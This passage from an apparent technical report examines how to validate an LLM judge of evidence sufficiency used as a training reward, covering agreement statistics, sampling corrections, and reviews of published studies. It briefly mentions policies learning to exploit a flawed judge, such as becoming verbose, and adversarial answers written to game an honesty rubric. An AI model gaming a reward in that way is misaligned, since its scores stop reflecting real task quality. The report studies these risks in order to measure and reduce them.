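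The same study found that raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. If raters and the judge both favour long descriptions, the labels can't be used to detect this systematic error, which teaches a policy to be verbose. Requiring raters to answer the question should reduce their bias, because a long description doesn't necessarily contain the answer.

### How many raters, and what their disagreement means

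If only one person rates each output, there is no way to tell how reliable the labels are. For *SAFE-MR*, a second person reviewed 600 of the 3,000 evidence packets without seeing the first person's answers, and the two agreed on 82 percent of them. At that rate, a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first on about 430 of the remaining 2,400 packets.

Three raters allow a majority vote, but the vote can be much less reliable than it looks. In Chen and colleagues' study, the raters split two to one on sufficiency for about 146 of the 600 traces. If every trace had a right verdict and each rater independently missed it 9 percent of the time, there would be about that many splits, and the majority would be wrong on only about 2 percent of traces.

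Suppose instead that raters always agree on 68 percent of traces and effectively toss a coin on the rest. This produces about the same number of splits, but no judge could be expected to match the majority on more than about 84 percent of traces. A judge that disagreed with people 16 percent of the time could already be as good as possible, in which case a stronger model wouldn't help.

Asking a fourth person to rate the split cases would distinguish these explanations. The fourth rater should side with the majority about five times in six if the splits come from occasional slips, but only about half the time if the cases are truly ambiguous.

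How much annotators disagree depends partly on the question. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), two annotators used the same short rule sheet to mark final answers as right or wrong. Their kappa was 0.88 on a set of trivia questions and 0.75 on a set of ambiguous ones. Extending this result from final answers to sufficiency is an inference, but sufficiency leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

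When competent people can't agree on whether an output is sufficient, the judge's verdict is close to arbitrary, and training on it pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction. A more precise criterion may resolve the disagreement. If it doesn't, the sufficiency reward shouldn't score those outputs.

### Settling and diagnosing disagreements

Chen and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote. Qiu and colleagues' two annotators resolved their 14 disagreements together, and *eTracer* used a third annotator. In *SAFE-MR*, annotators settled 36 of the 108 disagreements on further review, and the principal investigator decided the other 72. A vote is quick but hides gaps in the rules. Discussion can expose those gaps, although the more confident person may simply win. The team should keep the original labels whichever method it uses, because agreement measured after a discussion doesn't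 show how well people agree on their own.

Researchers also need to find out why people disagree with the automated label before counting the disagreements as errors. For example, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answers came from retrieved passages or from its memory. They replaced a value in the passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked the question again. A program labelled the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and as "memory" if it gave the original value.

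In an early blind round, people disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases (19 percent), but 15 of the 18 had the same cause. The program had changed the passages but not their titles. Under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", for example, the text might give the year as 2029. A model that took "2016" from the title was using the passages, but the program attributed its answer to memory.

Abbas and colleagues then replaced the value in titles too, and discarded cases where the value appeared in the question. The share of answers attributed to memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Treating the disagreements as random noise would have left the fault uncorrected, and collecting more data would only have made the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

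A later round used the corrected program, 120 answers from one model, and three annotators who weren't authors. The majority of annotators disagreed with the program on 20 of the 116 answers that had a label. In 18 of these, the program attributed the answer to the passages, while the annotators attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model repeated the false value but objected that it looked wrong.

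Abbas and colleagues see this as a limitation of blind validation, because people take a plainly false answer to be the model's own error. The criterion may also be at fault. A model that objects to a date is drawing on memory, so annotators who considered the whole answer had some reason to say that it used memory, while the program considered only the value. Instructions on how to judge such answers might have prevented most of the disagreements.

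For a sufficiency reward, someone should read every output on which the judge disagrees with most raters and record the cause. The cause may be a fault in the judge, the matcher or the stored answer, a rater's mistake, or a gap in the criterion. The raters and the judge may also have seen different material, for example if only the judge received the positions of the crops.

However, reviewing only these disagreements favours the judge. Each time a reviewer overturns a human label, agreement with the judge rises, but labels stay wrong where people and the judge made the same mistake. The team should therefore also review a random sample of the outputs on which people and the judge agreed, without telling the reviewer which outputs were disagreements. When the team changes a rule, it should relabel every output the rule affects.

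## Measuring agreement between the proxy judge and people

Once people have labelled a sample of outputs, the team can count how often the proxy judge disagreed with them. Suppose the team draws 200 outputs at random from the training logs, and people find 120 of them sufficient. Suppose also that the judge rejected 24 of those 120 and accepted 8 of the other 80.

| | Person: sufficient | Person: insufficient | Total |
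|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 96 | 8 | 104 |
| **Judge rejects** | 24 | 72 | 96 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The basic measures follow directly from the table:

accuracy = (96 + 72) / 200 = 0.84

false-negative rate = 24 / 120 = 20%

false-positive rate = 8 / 80 = 10%

Youden's J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70

false omission rate = 24 / 96 = 25%

An accuracy of 0.84 means that 32 of 200 verdicts were wrong. The false-negative rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 32 were false positives, to 27 percent, if all were false negatives.

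Computing Cohen's kappa requires the agreement expected by chance. People accept 60 percent of the outputs and the judge accepts 52 percent. If both kept those proportions but gave their verdicts at random, they would agree on about half of the outputs:

chance agreement = 0.60 × 0.52 + 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.504

kappa = (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68

The judge therefore achieves 68 percent of the possible improvement over chance.

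All of these figures would be somewhat different in another sample of 200. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for a proportion p measured on n items, even when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, 24 rejections out of 120 sufficient outputs give an interval of about 14 to 28 percent for the false-negative rate. The sample size is 120 because only sufficient outputs can be falsely rejected. The false-positive rate is estimated from only 80 insufficient outputs, and its interval is 5 to 19 percent. The interval for J is roughly 0.60 to 0.80.

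### When almost every output is sufficient

Suppose training improves the outputs so that 190 of the next 200 are sufficient, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge then rejects 38 sufficient outputs and accepts 1 insufficient one. The last column of the table below shows the results for a useless judge that accepts all 200.

| | Judge, 120 of 200 sufficient | Same judge, 190 of 200 sufficient | Accepts everything, 190 of 200 sufficient |
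|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.84 | 0.805 | 0.95 |
| **False-negative rate** | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| **Youden's J** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Kappa falls from 0.68 to 0.25 although the judge is no worse at telling sufficient outputs from insufficient ones. Chance agreement has risen to 0.74, which leaves little room to improve on it. The low value does reflect a real problem, since 38 of the judge's 47 rejections are now wrong. But a team that tracked kappa during training could conclude that the judge was getting worse when only the policy had changed.

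Worse, accuracy ranks the useless judge above the useful one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, criticise precision and F1, two other common measures, for the same fault and recommend choosing judges by J. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on sufficient and insufficient outputs, ranks judges in the same order because it equals (1 + J)/2. J suits their purpose of comparing models because the measured difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both. With J at 0.70, a policy that is 10 points better than another will appear 7 points better.

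Kappa can fall to zero even when two raters hardly ever disagree. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that builds retrieval systems and uses GPT-4o mini to judge them. To test the judge, two people independently rated the same material. In one task, which is close to judging sufficiency, the rater decides whether the retrieved passages support each statement in a reference answer.

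For questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one person accepted all 30 statements and the other accepted 29. Their raw agreement was 0.967, but their kappa was 0.000. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and because the first person accepted everything, the agreement expected by chance was also 29/30.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no verdict, it uses

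chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. This quantity is largest, at 0.5, when the raters accept half the items, and it shrinks as one verdict becomes dominant. For the 30 statements, π is 0.983, chance agreement is 0.033 and AC1 is 0.966, which describes the two people's near-perfect agreement much better than zero does.

However, AC1 can be high even when a judge fails to recognise the rarer kind of output. In another task, the raters checked 175 statements from generated answers about a policy brief. GPT-4o mini agreed with the people on 93.1 percent of them on average, and AC1 was 0.926, close to the 0.948 between the two people. But kappa was −0.010, compared with 0.615 between the people. Nearly all the statements were supported, and the few that the judge rejected were hardly ever the ones that people rejected. The judge did no better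 than chance on the unsupported statements, although Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong.

The judge also made false rejections on the *Alice* statements. Its agreement with the two people averaged 0.817 and its kappa averaged −0.029. These values are possible only if it rejected five statements, all of which both people had accepted, and accepted the single statement that one person had rejected. AC1 was 0.780, which does not show that both people disagreed with every rejection the judge made. Any summary statistic should be reported with the four counts in the table, because readers can calculate every measure from them.

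### Undoing the sampling

The calculations so far assume a random sample. If the team samples the judge's acceptances and rejections separately, it has to weight the labels before computing the error rates.

Suppose the judge accepts 6,000 of 10,000 outputs and rejects 4,000. The team labels 100 from each group and finds that 95 of the accepted outputs and 30 of the rejected ones are sufficient. The false omission rate is 30 percent and needs no correction, because it concerns only the rejected group. Pooling the labels to get the false-negative rate gives 30 / (95 + 30), or 24 percent. This is too high, because each labelled rejection represents 40 outputs and each labelled acceptance represents 60. The correction scales each group back to its true size:

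sufficient and accepted = 0.95 × 6,000 = 5,700

sufficient and rejected = 0.30 × 4,000 = 1,200

false-negative rate = 1,200 / (5,700 + 1,200) ≈ 17%

The same method gives a false-positive rate of 300 / 3,100, or about 10 percent, where pooling would have given 7 percent.

Sampling by verdict is worth the extra arithmetic because it gives the corrected false-negative rate a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 6 points for 200 outputs drawn at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rejected group. Labelling 150 rejections and 50 acceptances would reduce the margin a little further, but would make the estimate of the false-positive rate less precise.

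### What small samples leave open

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a check with excellent main results that still leaves a lot of uncertainty. The benchmark contains questions that the supplied evidence can't settle. One model writes a marking scheme for each question, and another writes an answer designed to score well under it. A verifier, Claude Opus 5, checks that answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. The verifier judges honesty, not sufficiency, but the statistics work the same way.

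One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The author and the verifier agreed that 13 answers broke the rules and 25 didn't. The verifier flagged one answer that the author considered honest and missed one that the author considered a violation. Agreement was 95 percent and kappa was 0.89.

The verifier caught 13 of 14 violations, or 93 percent, with a Wilson interval of 69 to 99 percent. It also flagged 1 of 26 honest answers, which is the equivalent of a false rejection, and the interval for that rate is 1 to 19 percent. A rate of 1 percent would hardly matter to a training run, but 19 percent would be about as bad as the invented judge's rate.

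The sample also needs the correction for sampling by verdict, because Qin and colleagues chose 14 answers that the verifier had flagged and 26 that it hadn't. Of the 26, 13 were honest answers written in advance. The other 13 came from the attacking model and include the one miss. In the benchmark's surviving records, the verifier flagged 522 of 2,100 attack answers. If the 40-item sample is representative of these, about 485 of the flagged answers and 121 of the 1,578 unflagged ones are true violations. The verifier would then catch 80 percent of violations instead of 93. The interval for one miss in 13 is 1 to 33 percent, so the true figure could be between 48 and 96 percent.

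A further experiment shows that this uncertainty matters. Qin and colleagues took 45 attack answers and changed only the verifier. The share of attacks judged successful was 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 5, 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two verifiers flagged every answer that Opus 5 had flagged, and many more. Either Opus 5 missed a lot of violations on these harder questions, or the others were too strict. The human check covered different answers, so it can't settle this, and it had only one rater.

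If the false-negative rate is near 20 percent, estimating it with a margin of error of 5 points requires about 250 sufficient outputs. If 60 percent of outputs are sufficient, that means labelling about 410 at random. Zero false rejections among 30 sufficient outputs is still compatible with a rate of 11 percent. These figures assume independent outputs. If the sample includes several outputs for the same question, the confidence interval should come from repeatedly resampling whole questions.

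### Comparing the judge with another person

The simplest benchmark for the judge's agreement with each person is the people's agreement with each other. Rehman and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o mini decide whether individual passages were useful. Both verdicts were common, so kappa was informative. It was 0.89 to 0.93 between the two people, depending on the source document, and 0.59 to 0.72 between GPT-4o mini and the people, so a second person would clearly have been a better rater than the model.

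*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same outputs, usually 50 to 100. The test sets aside each person in turn and measures how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people.

With three raters, A, B and C, and a yes-or-no verdict, the test compares A and the judge by how well each matches B and C. If B and C disagree about an output, A and the judge each match exactly one of them, so the result is a tie. If B and C agree and only one of A and the judge matches them, that one wins. If both or neither match, it is a tie. For example, over 100 outputs the judge might win 5 and A might win 11, with 84 ties. Ties count for both sides, so the judge does at least as well as A on 89 percent of outputs, and A does at least as well as the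 judge on 95 percent.

The judge may fall short by a margin ε, because it is so much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 if the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.2 if they are experts. The judge beats A if its shortfall, here 0.06, is significantly smaller than ε:

t = (0.06 − ε) / 0.04

The judge wins clearly when ε is 0.2 (t = −3.5), but the result isn't significant when ε is 0.1 (t = −1.0). The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the people after correcting for multiple tests. Because ε depends on whom the team hired, the same verdicts can pass or fail.

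A pass is also weaker evidence that the judge is suitable as a reward than that it is suitable for ordinary annotation, because the test doesn't distinguish false rejections from false acceptances. Suppose B and C agreed that 50 of the 100 outputs were sufficient, and all 11 of the judge's losses came from rejecting outputs among those 50. The judge would still beat A with ε at 0.2, but its false-negative rate on those 50 outputs would be at least 22 percent.

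Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove the requirement that the same people label every output, which is hard to meet when many raters each do a few. Their procedure repeatedly draws three human labels per item and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's verdict and computes alpha again. The judge passes if, allowing for sampling error, alpha doesn't fall by more than

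margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The margin is therefore narrow when people agree strongly. On Flickr8k, a set of captioned images, human agreement was 0.87, so a judge could lower it by only 0.013 and still pass. Even the best judge lowered it to 0.85, so none passed. Agreement among Chen and colleagues' raters on whether records were sufficient was 0.674, so a judge could lower it by 0.033.

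Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

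Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the people. When human agreement is very low, the newer test's margin also becomes so wide that random verdicts can pass. Omar and colleagues saw this in simulations when agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above.

### Breaking the errors down

When Calderon and colleagues split three of their datasets by the feature being rated, the same judge often passed for some features and failed for others. On skin-lesion images, every model they tried passed for colour features, such as the number of colours, but the models struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. A single result for the whole dataset would have been misleading about both kinds of feature.

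For a sufficiency reward, it is useful to divide outputs by features the policy can change, such as format and length, because training favours whichever form the judge accepts more often. Suppose 60 of the 120 sufficient outputs in the first example are prose and 60 are tables, and the judge rejects 6 of the prose outputs and 18 of the tables. The overall false-negative rate is 20 percent, but it is 10 percent for prose and 30 percent for tables. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

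Finer divisions leave few labels in each cell. If the team splits the 120 sufficient outputs evenly into eight cells by features that don't depend on the verdict, such as format, difficulty and training stage, each cell has 15. If the judge rejects three of the 15, the interval for its false-rejection rate is 7 to 45 percent. Checking eight cells also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5 percent chance of one, the chance of at least one is about 34 percent. A team that finds a suspicious cell should therefore label a fresh sample of the same kind of output before changing the judge.

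An effect of question difficulty can also look like an effect of format. If the policy mostly writes tables for hard questions, the judge may reject more tables because it fails on hard questions. Comparing prose and tables for the same questions separates the two explanations. Rewriting the tables as prose without changing their content, as in Xin's method, gives a cleaner comparison.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

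Once a team has estimated the judge's error rates, it can correct figures based on far more outputs than people could label. If u is the true share of insufficient outputs and f the false-negative rate, the judge's rejection rate is f + J·u. Solving for u gives:

u = (rejection rate − f) / J

Suppose a judge that wrongly rejects 20 percent of sufficient outputs and wrongly accepts 10 percent of insufficient ones rejects 41 percent of 10,000 new outputs. The corrected estimate of the insufficient share is (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 30 percent. The uncorrected rejection rate would overstate that share by 11 percentage points.

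*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The paper counts a failure as a positive, so a false rejection of a good output is a false positive in its terms. Suppose the limit is 40 percent insufficient outputs. If the policy were exactly at that limit, the judge would reject 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 48 percent, of its outputs. To pass, the policy's rejection rate must be far enough below 48 percent to allow for uncertainty about both the new outputs and the judge's error rates. If the error rates are estimated from the 200 labelled outputs, the rejection rate must be below about 44 percent at the usual 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a model, so the observed 41 percent passes.

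Most of the allowance is needed because the labelled set is small. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, 47 percent would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap", and labelling more outputs is the main way to reduce it.

The 10,000 extra verdicts may not help at all. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely to pass a good model than a test that uses only the human labels. For a true share close to the limit α, and with g as the judge's false-positive rate, it becomes:

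J² > [α · g(1 − g) + (1 − α) · f(1 − f)] / [α(1 − α)]

For the example judge, J² is 0.49 and the right-hand side is 0.55, so the team would do slightly better by ignoring the judge and using its 200 labels directly. If the false-negative rate were 10 percent, J² would be 0.64 and the right-hand side 0.375, so the judge would help. The researchers' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers broadly agree with the theory. When the judge was reliable, their test did considerably better than human labels alone.

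An alternative called prediction-powered inference usually did better still. It starts from the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled set. Suppose the judge accepts 54 percent of a large batch. In a random sample of 200 from that batch, people accept 60 percent and the judge accepts 52 percent. The estimate is then 54 + (60 − 52), or 62 percent sufficient. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, so with the best weight it never does worse than using the human labels alone.

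That method needs labels from the batch being measured. If the true share later rises to 70 percent, the example judge will accept 59 percent, and adding the old difference of 8 points gives only 67 percent. The formula based on error rates gives the correct 70 percent if those rates haven't changed. This favours the formula during training, which is meant to change the share of sufficient outputs, but the error rates may also change if the policy adopts new forms.

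Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how much any such method can save. They consider unbiased estimates based on random samples and yes-or-no verdicts. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the first example, ρ is 0.69, so the 200 labels are worth at most about 380. When 190 of 200 outputs are sufficient, ρ falls to 0.36 with the same error rates, and 200 labels are worth at most 230. The saving nearly disappears late in training, when false rejections make up most of the judge's rejections.

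Their main result is that the factor can't exceed two if the judge's accuracy is no higher than the success rate of the model it evaluates. The second batch meets this condition, since the judge is right 80.5 percent of the time and the policy succeeds 95 percent of the time. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, which suggests that averaging a reader's results over several attempts would help too. The limit of two doesn't apply where judging is much easier than the task.

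High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels will be needed. If 95 percent of outputs are sufficient, a judge that accepts a random 95 percent of them will agree with people 90.5 percent of the time, and its estimate of the share of sufficient outputs will be right on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are sufficient, so they can't replace any human labels.

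High agreement also doesn't ensure that the judge will rank policies correctly. Dorner and colleagues consider models that correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge answers correctly. These models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks every right answer as a mistake, so better models get lower scores. In a more realistic test, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which is 79 percent accurate on MMLU, and it got the order of the top ten models badly wrong.

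If a later version of a policy improves mainly by writing sufficient descriptions that the judge can't use, its acceptance rate won't rise, and may fall if those descriptions replace ones the judge accepted. Comparing two stages of training therefore requires human labels from both.

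## What published comparisons with human raters found

Four published studies compare automated and human verdicts on whether evidence was sufficient, or on a closely related question. Joren and colleagues ran the earliest, on 115 questions paired with retrieved text. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on image crops. *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for retrieval systems. Models labelled whether each chunk of text could answer a question, and three people checked a sample of the labels. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to search Wikipedia only when necessary. They used one judge to flag needless searches and another to flag missing ones, and audited both by hand.

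Joren and colleagues report recall, the share of sufficient contexts that the judge accepted. The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. For Liu and colleagues, the rate can be calculated from figures in their appendix. The other two studies report overall agreement, which only sets an upper limit on the rate.

| Study | Judge | Items | Human raters | Reported result | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
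| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, as a reader | Crops from 544 cases (V* Bench), 577 (HR-Bench 4K) and 561 (HR-Bench 8K) | Number not stated | Kappa 0.811, 0.765 and 0.727 | 7%, 17% and 22% |
| Joren and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a direct rater | 115 question-context pairs | Four annotators credited | Precision and recall both 0.935 | 6% |
| *HiPRAG*, needless searches | GPT-4.1 mini | Steps from 200 attempts | Number not stated | 98.3% accuracy | At most about 2% |
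| *HiPRAG*, missing searches | GPT-5 mini | Steps from the same 200 attempts | Number not stated | 95.6% accuracy | At most about 7% |
| *MIRAGE* | Command-R, then Llama-3.1-8B | 500 chunks for 100 questions | Three | 95% agreement; alpha 0.85 among people | At most about 17% |

In the two *HiPRAG* rows, a false negative is a good step that the judge flags as a mistake.

### False rejections of image crops

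Liu and colleagues labelled every V* Bench case in which DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner or the model they had trained with their sufficiency reward used its zoom tool. They also labelled a sample from HR-Bench, which has questions about very large images and comes in 4K and 8K versions. GPT-4o's verdict on each case was the majority result of its five attempts to answer. The kappas in the table are for sufficiency. The same appendix gives lower kappas, from 0.70 to 0.80, for whether the crops were relevant to the policy's answer.

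The four counts behind each kappa follow from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

On V* Bench, GPT-4o's judgements differed from the human labels in 50 of 544 cases, so false positives and false negatives total 50. With an F1 of 0.921, there must be 292 true positives. People judged the crops sufficient in 313 cases, which leaves 21 false negatives.

| | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
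|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient, accepted** | 292 | 247 | 174 |
| **Sufficient, rejected** | 21 | 51 | 50 |
| **Insufficient, accepted** | 29 | 17 | 22 |
| **Insufficient, rejected** | 202 | 262 | 315 |
| **False-negative rate** | 6.7% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| **False-positive rate** | 12.6% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| **False omission rate** | 9.4% | 16.3% | 13.7% |
| **Youden's J** | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o's false-negative rate more than triples from V* Bench to the 8K images, but kappa falls only from 0.81 to 0.73. A reader who saw only the kappas would probably think GPT-4o was about equally suitable as a judge for both.

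Many of GPT-4o's errors were on questions about how several objects relate. It rejected 28 percent of the sufficient crops for such questions in the 4K sample and 35 percent in the 8K sample, compared with 11 and 14 percent for questions about a single object. On V* Bench, its main error on questions about several objects was accepting insufficient crops. It accepted 17 percent of them, compared with 3 percent for questions about a single object. Guessing may explain this, since a reader that can't tell whether one object is to the left or right of another still has an even chance of being right.

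These errors distort comparisons between models. In the 8K sample, people judged 37 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's cases and 58 percent of the trained model's cases sufficient, an improvement of 21 points. GPT-4o judged 35 percent and 46 percent sufficient, an improvement of 12 points. A judge with a J of 0.71 and the same error rates for both models would have shown an improvement of about 15 points.

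The distortion is larger for questions about several objects. In the 8K sample, the human labels show a rise from 31 to 42 percent, but GPT-4o's verdicts show none. On V* Bench, GPT-4o's verdicts show a rise of 21 points, compared with 8 in the human labels. Each of these figures is based on 72 to 90 cases per model, so chance could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4o and people agreed on which model was best overall, but advise caution about the size of the gaps.

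### Direct raters and readers on the same passages

Joren and colleagues drew their 115 pairs from four question-answering datasets and made them hard on purpose. For example, an insufficient context often mentions the person or thing in the question. Their published scores are consistent with 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient contexts. The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example, rejected four sufficient contexts and accepted four insufficient ones. The interval for its false-negative rate is wide, from 3 to 15 percent, because there were only 62 sufficient contexts.

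They also had five models answer the questions from the same contexts, and another model graded the answers. They were studying retrieval systems, but the results show how these models would have done as readers if a right answer counts as acceptance and a wrong answer or an abstention counts as rejection.

| Judge | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct raters** | | |
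| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an example | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without an example | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | 6.5% | 18.9% |
| **Checks for the reference answer** | | |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the context implies it | 27.4% | 5.7% |
| Text search for it in the context | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| **Readers** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.9% | 9.6% |
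| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28.6% | 9.6% |

The readers' percentages fit 63 sufficient contexts instead of 62, a discrepancy too small to matter here.

Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected four sufficient contexts when it rated them and ten when it had to answer from them. Part of this gap comes from Joren and colleagues' definition, which also counts a context as sufficient if it supports a wrong answer. A training reward should reject such contexts. The same caveat applies to the two checks for the reference answer. Some of the remaining gap is probably real, because working out an answer is harder than recognising that someone could.

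The readers also failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained in seven of its nine failures, while Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained in only one of its ten. Removing the option to say "I don't know" might therefore help much more with some readers than with others.

A strict matching program would have raised the readers' false-negative rates. On a separate set of multi-step questions, Joren and colleagues compared their model grader with a check for the exact reference answer. Where their rater had judged the context sufficient, the grader accepted 83 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, while the exact check accepted 60 percent. For example, the exact check rejected "August 13, 1896" because the dataset had "13 August 1896".

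FLAMe's high false-positive rate may come partly from how it was used. The model can't take in a long context at once, so the context was split into pieces and accepted if any piece passed. Each additional piece adds another chance of a mistaken acceptance.

Results from *MIRAGE* also suggest that models answer a fair number of questions wrongly even when the passage is sufficient. When Park and colleagues gave models a chunk that the automated labels marked as sufficient, GPT-4o answered 91 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 2 7B answered 83 percent. The test favoured the models, because the researchers had already used another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to check that the chunks led to right answers. In one example, the question is what the Australian resort of Torquay would be called if it had kept its original name. The passage gives the original name as Spring Creek, but the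 model answered Puebla, which the passage mentions as the name used in an 1882 directory.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

In *HiPRAG*, language models judge each step. To test whether a search was needless, the training code has the policy answer its own search query without search results. GPT-4.1 mini compares this answer with the conclusion the policy reached after searching, and if the two mean the same, the search counts as needless. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct, and an error counts as a missing search. If the final answer and format are right, the policy earns a bonus of up to 0.4, in proportion to the share of steps with neither a needless nor a missing search.

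The first verdict is about whether the policy's memory was enough and the second is about correctness, so neither is quite a judgement of sufficiency. Wu, Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalise steps that are correct but incomplete. They argue that completeness depends on the policy's overall plan and is too subjective to judge from one step, and that penalising incomplete steps would push the policy towards needless searches.

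For the audit, they took 200 random attempts at test questions and labelled every step. The 98.3 percent accuracy for needless searches sounds excellent, but needless searches were rare. In the main run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the judge flagged 4.9 percent of searches. Suppose the audited steps were similar. Out of 1,000 searches, the judge would flag 49 and make 17 errors, which could be of either kind:

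| | All 17 errors are false flags | All 17 errors are missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Good searches flagged** | 17 of 968 (1.8%) | 0 of 934 |
| **Needless searches missed** | 0 of 32 | 17 of 66 (26%) |
| **Flags that are wrong** | 17 of 49 (35%) | 0 of 49 |
| **Accuracy of a judge that never flags anything** | 96.8% | 93.4% |

The accuracy figure shows that the judge rarely flagged a good search, but not whether its flags are reliable. For the policy with the fewest needless searches, the judge flagged only 2.3 percent of searches, so up to 17 of every 23 flags could be wrong at the same accuracy.

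The 95.6 percent figure for missing searches is lower but more informative. In the same run, the judge flagged 38 percent of the steps without a search, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right only 57 to 66 percent of the time. If every error was a false flag, the judge flagged 6.6 percent of the good steps.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training with weaker judges, two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. These agreed with the human labels on 96.5 percent of searches and 92.5 percent of the other steps. The policy's accuracy on final answers was 63.4 percent, compared with 64.1 percent with the original judges. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of false flags from those of missed cases. The researchers consider the main risk to be a judge failing to flag a missing search. They call this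 a false negative because they treat a flag as the positive result, but in this report's terms it is a false positive.

The 95 percent agreement in *MIRAGE* is consistent with a similar range of false-negative rates. The benchmark has five chunks per question, and Park and colleagues' retrieval results imply that about 1.2 of them are sufficient, or about 120 in the sample of 500. Disagreement on 5 percent of the sample is 25 chunks. If people considered all 25 sufficient and the automated labels didn't, the false-negative rate would be 25 / 145, or 17 percent. If the disagreements all went the other way, it would be zero.

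### Whether people agreed with each other

Of the four studies, *MIRAGE* gives the clearest evidence that the human labels are reliable. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. Since about a quarter of the chunks were sufficient, two people gave the same verdict on roughly 94 to 96 percent of all chunks. The automated labels therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

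Judging those chunks was relatively easy, because each question needed only one fact from a short passage. When Chen and colleagues' annotators judged whether records from a series of images were enough, their kappa was only 0.674. Judging crops from crowded scenes may be closer to this second task.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other, so another person might also have rejected some of GPT-4o's 50 apparent false negatives on the 8K images. This matters most for questions about several objects, where the measured rate is highest and people probably also find the judgement hardest.

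Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe their audit as a manual inspection of the detection results, which suggests the inspectors could see the judge's verdicts. If so, the accuracy figures may be too high.

### Judges and outputs that training didn't use

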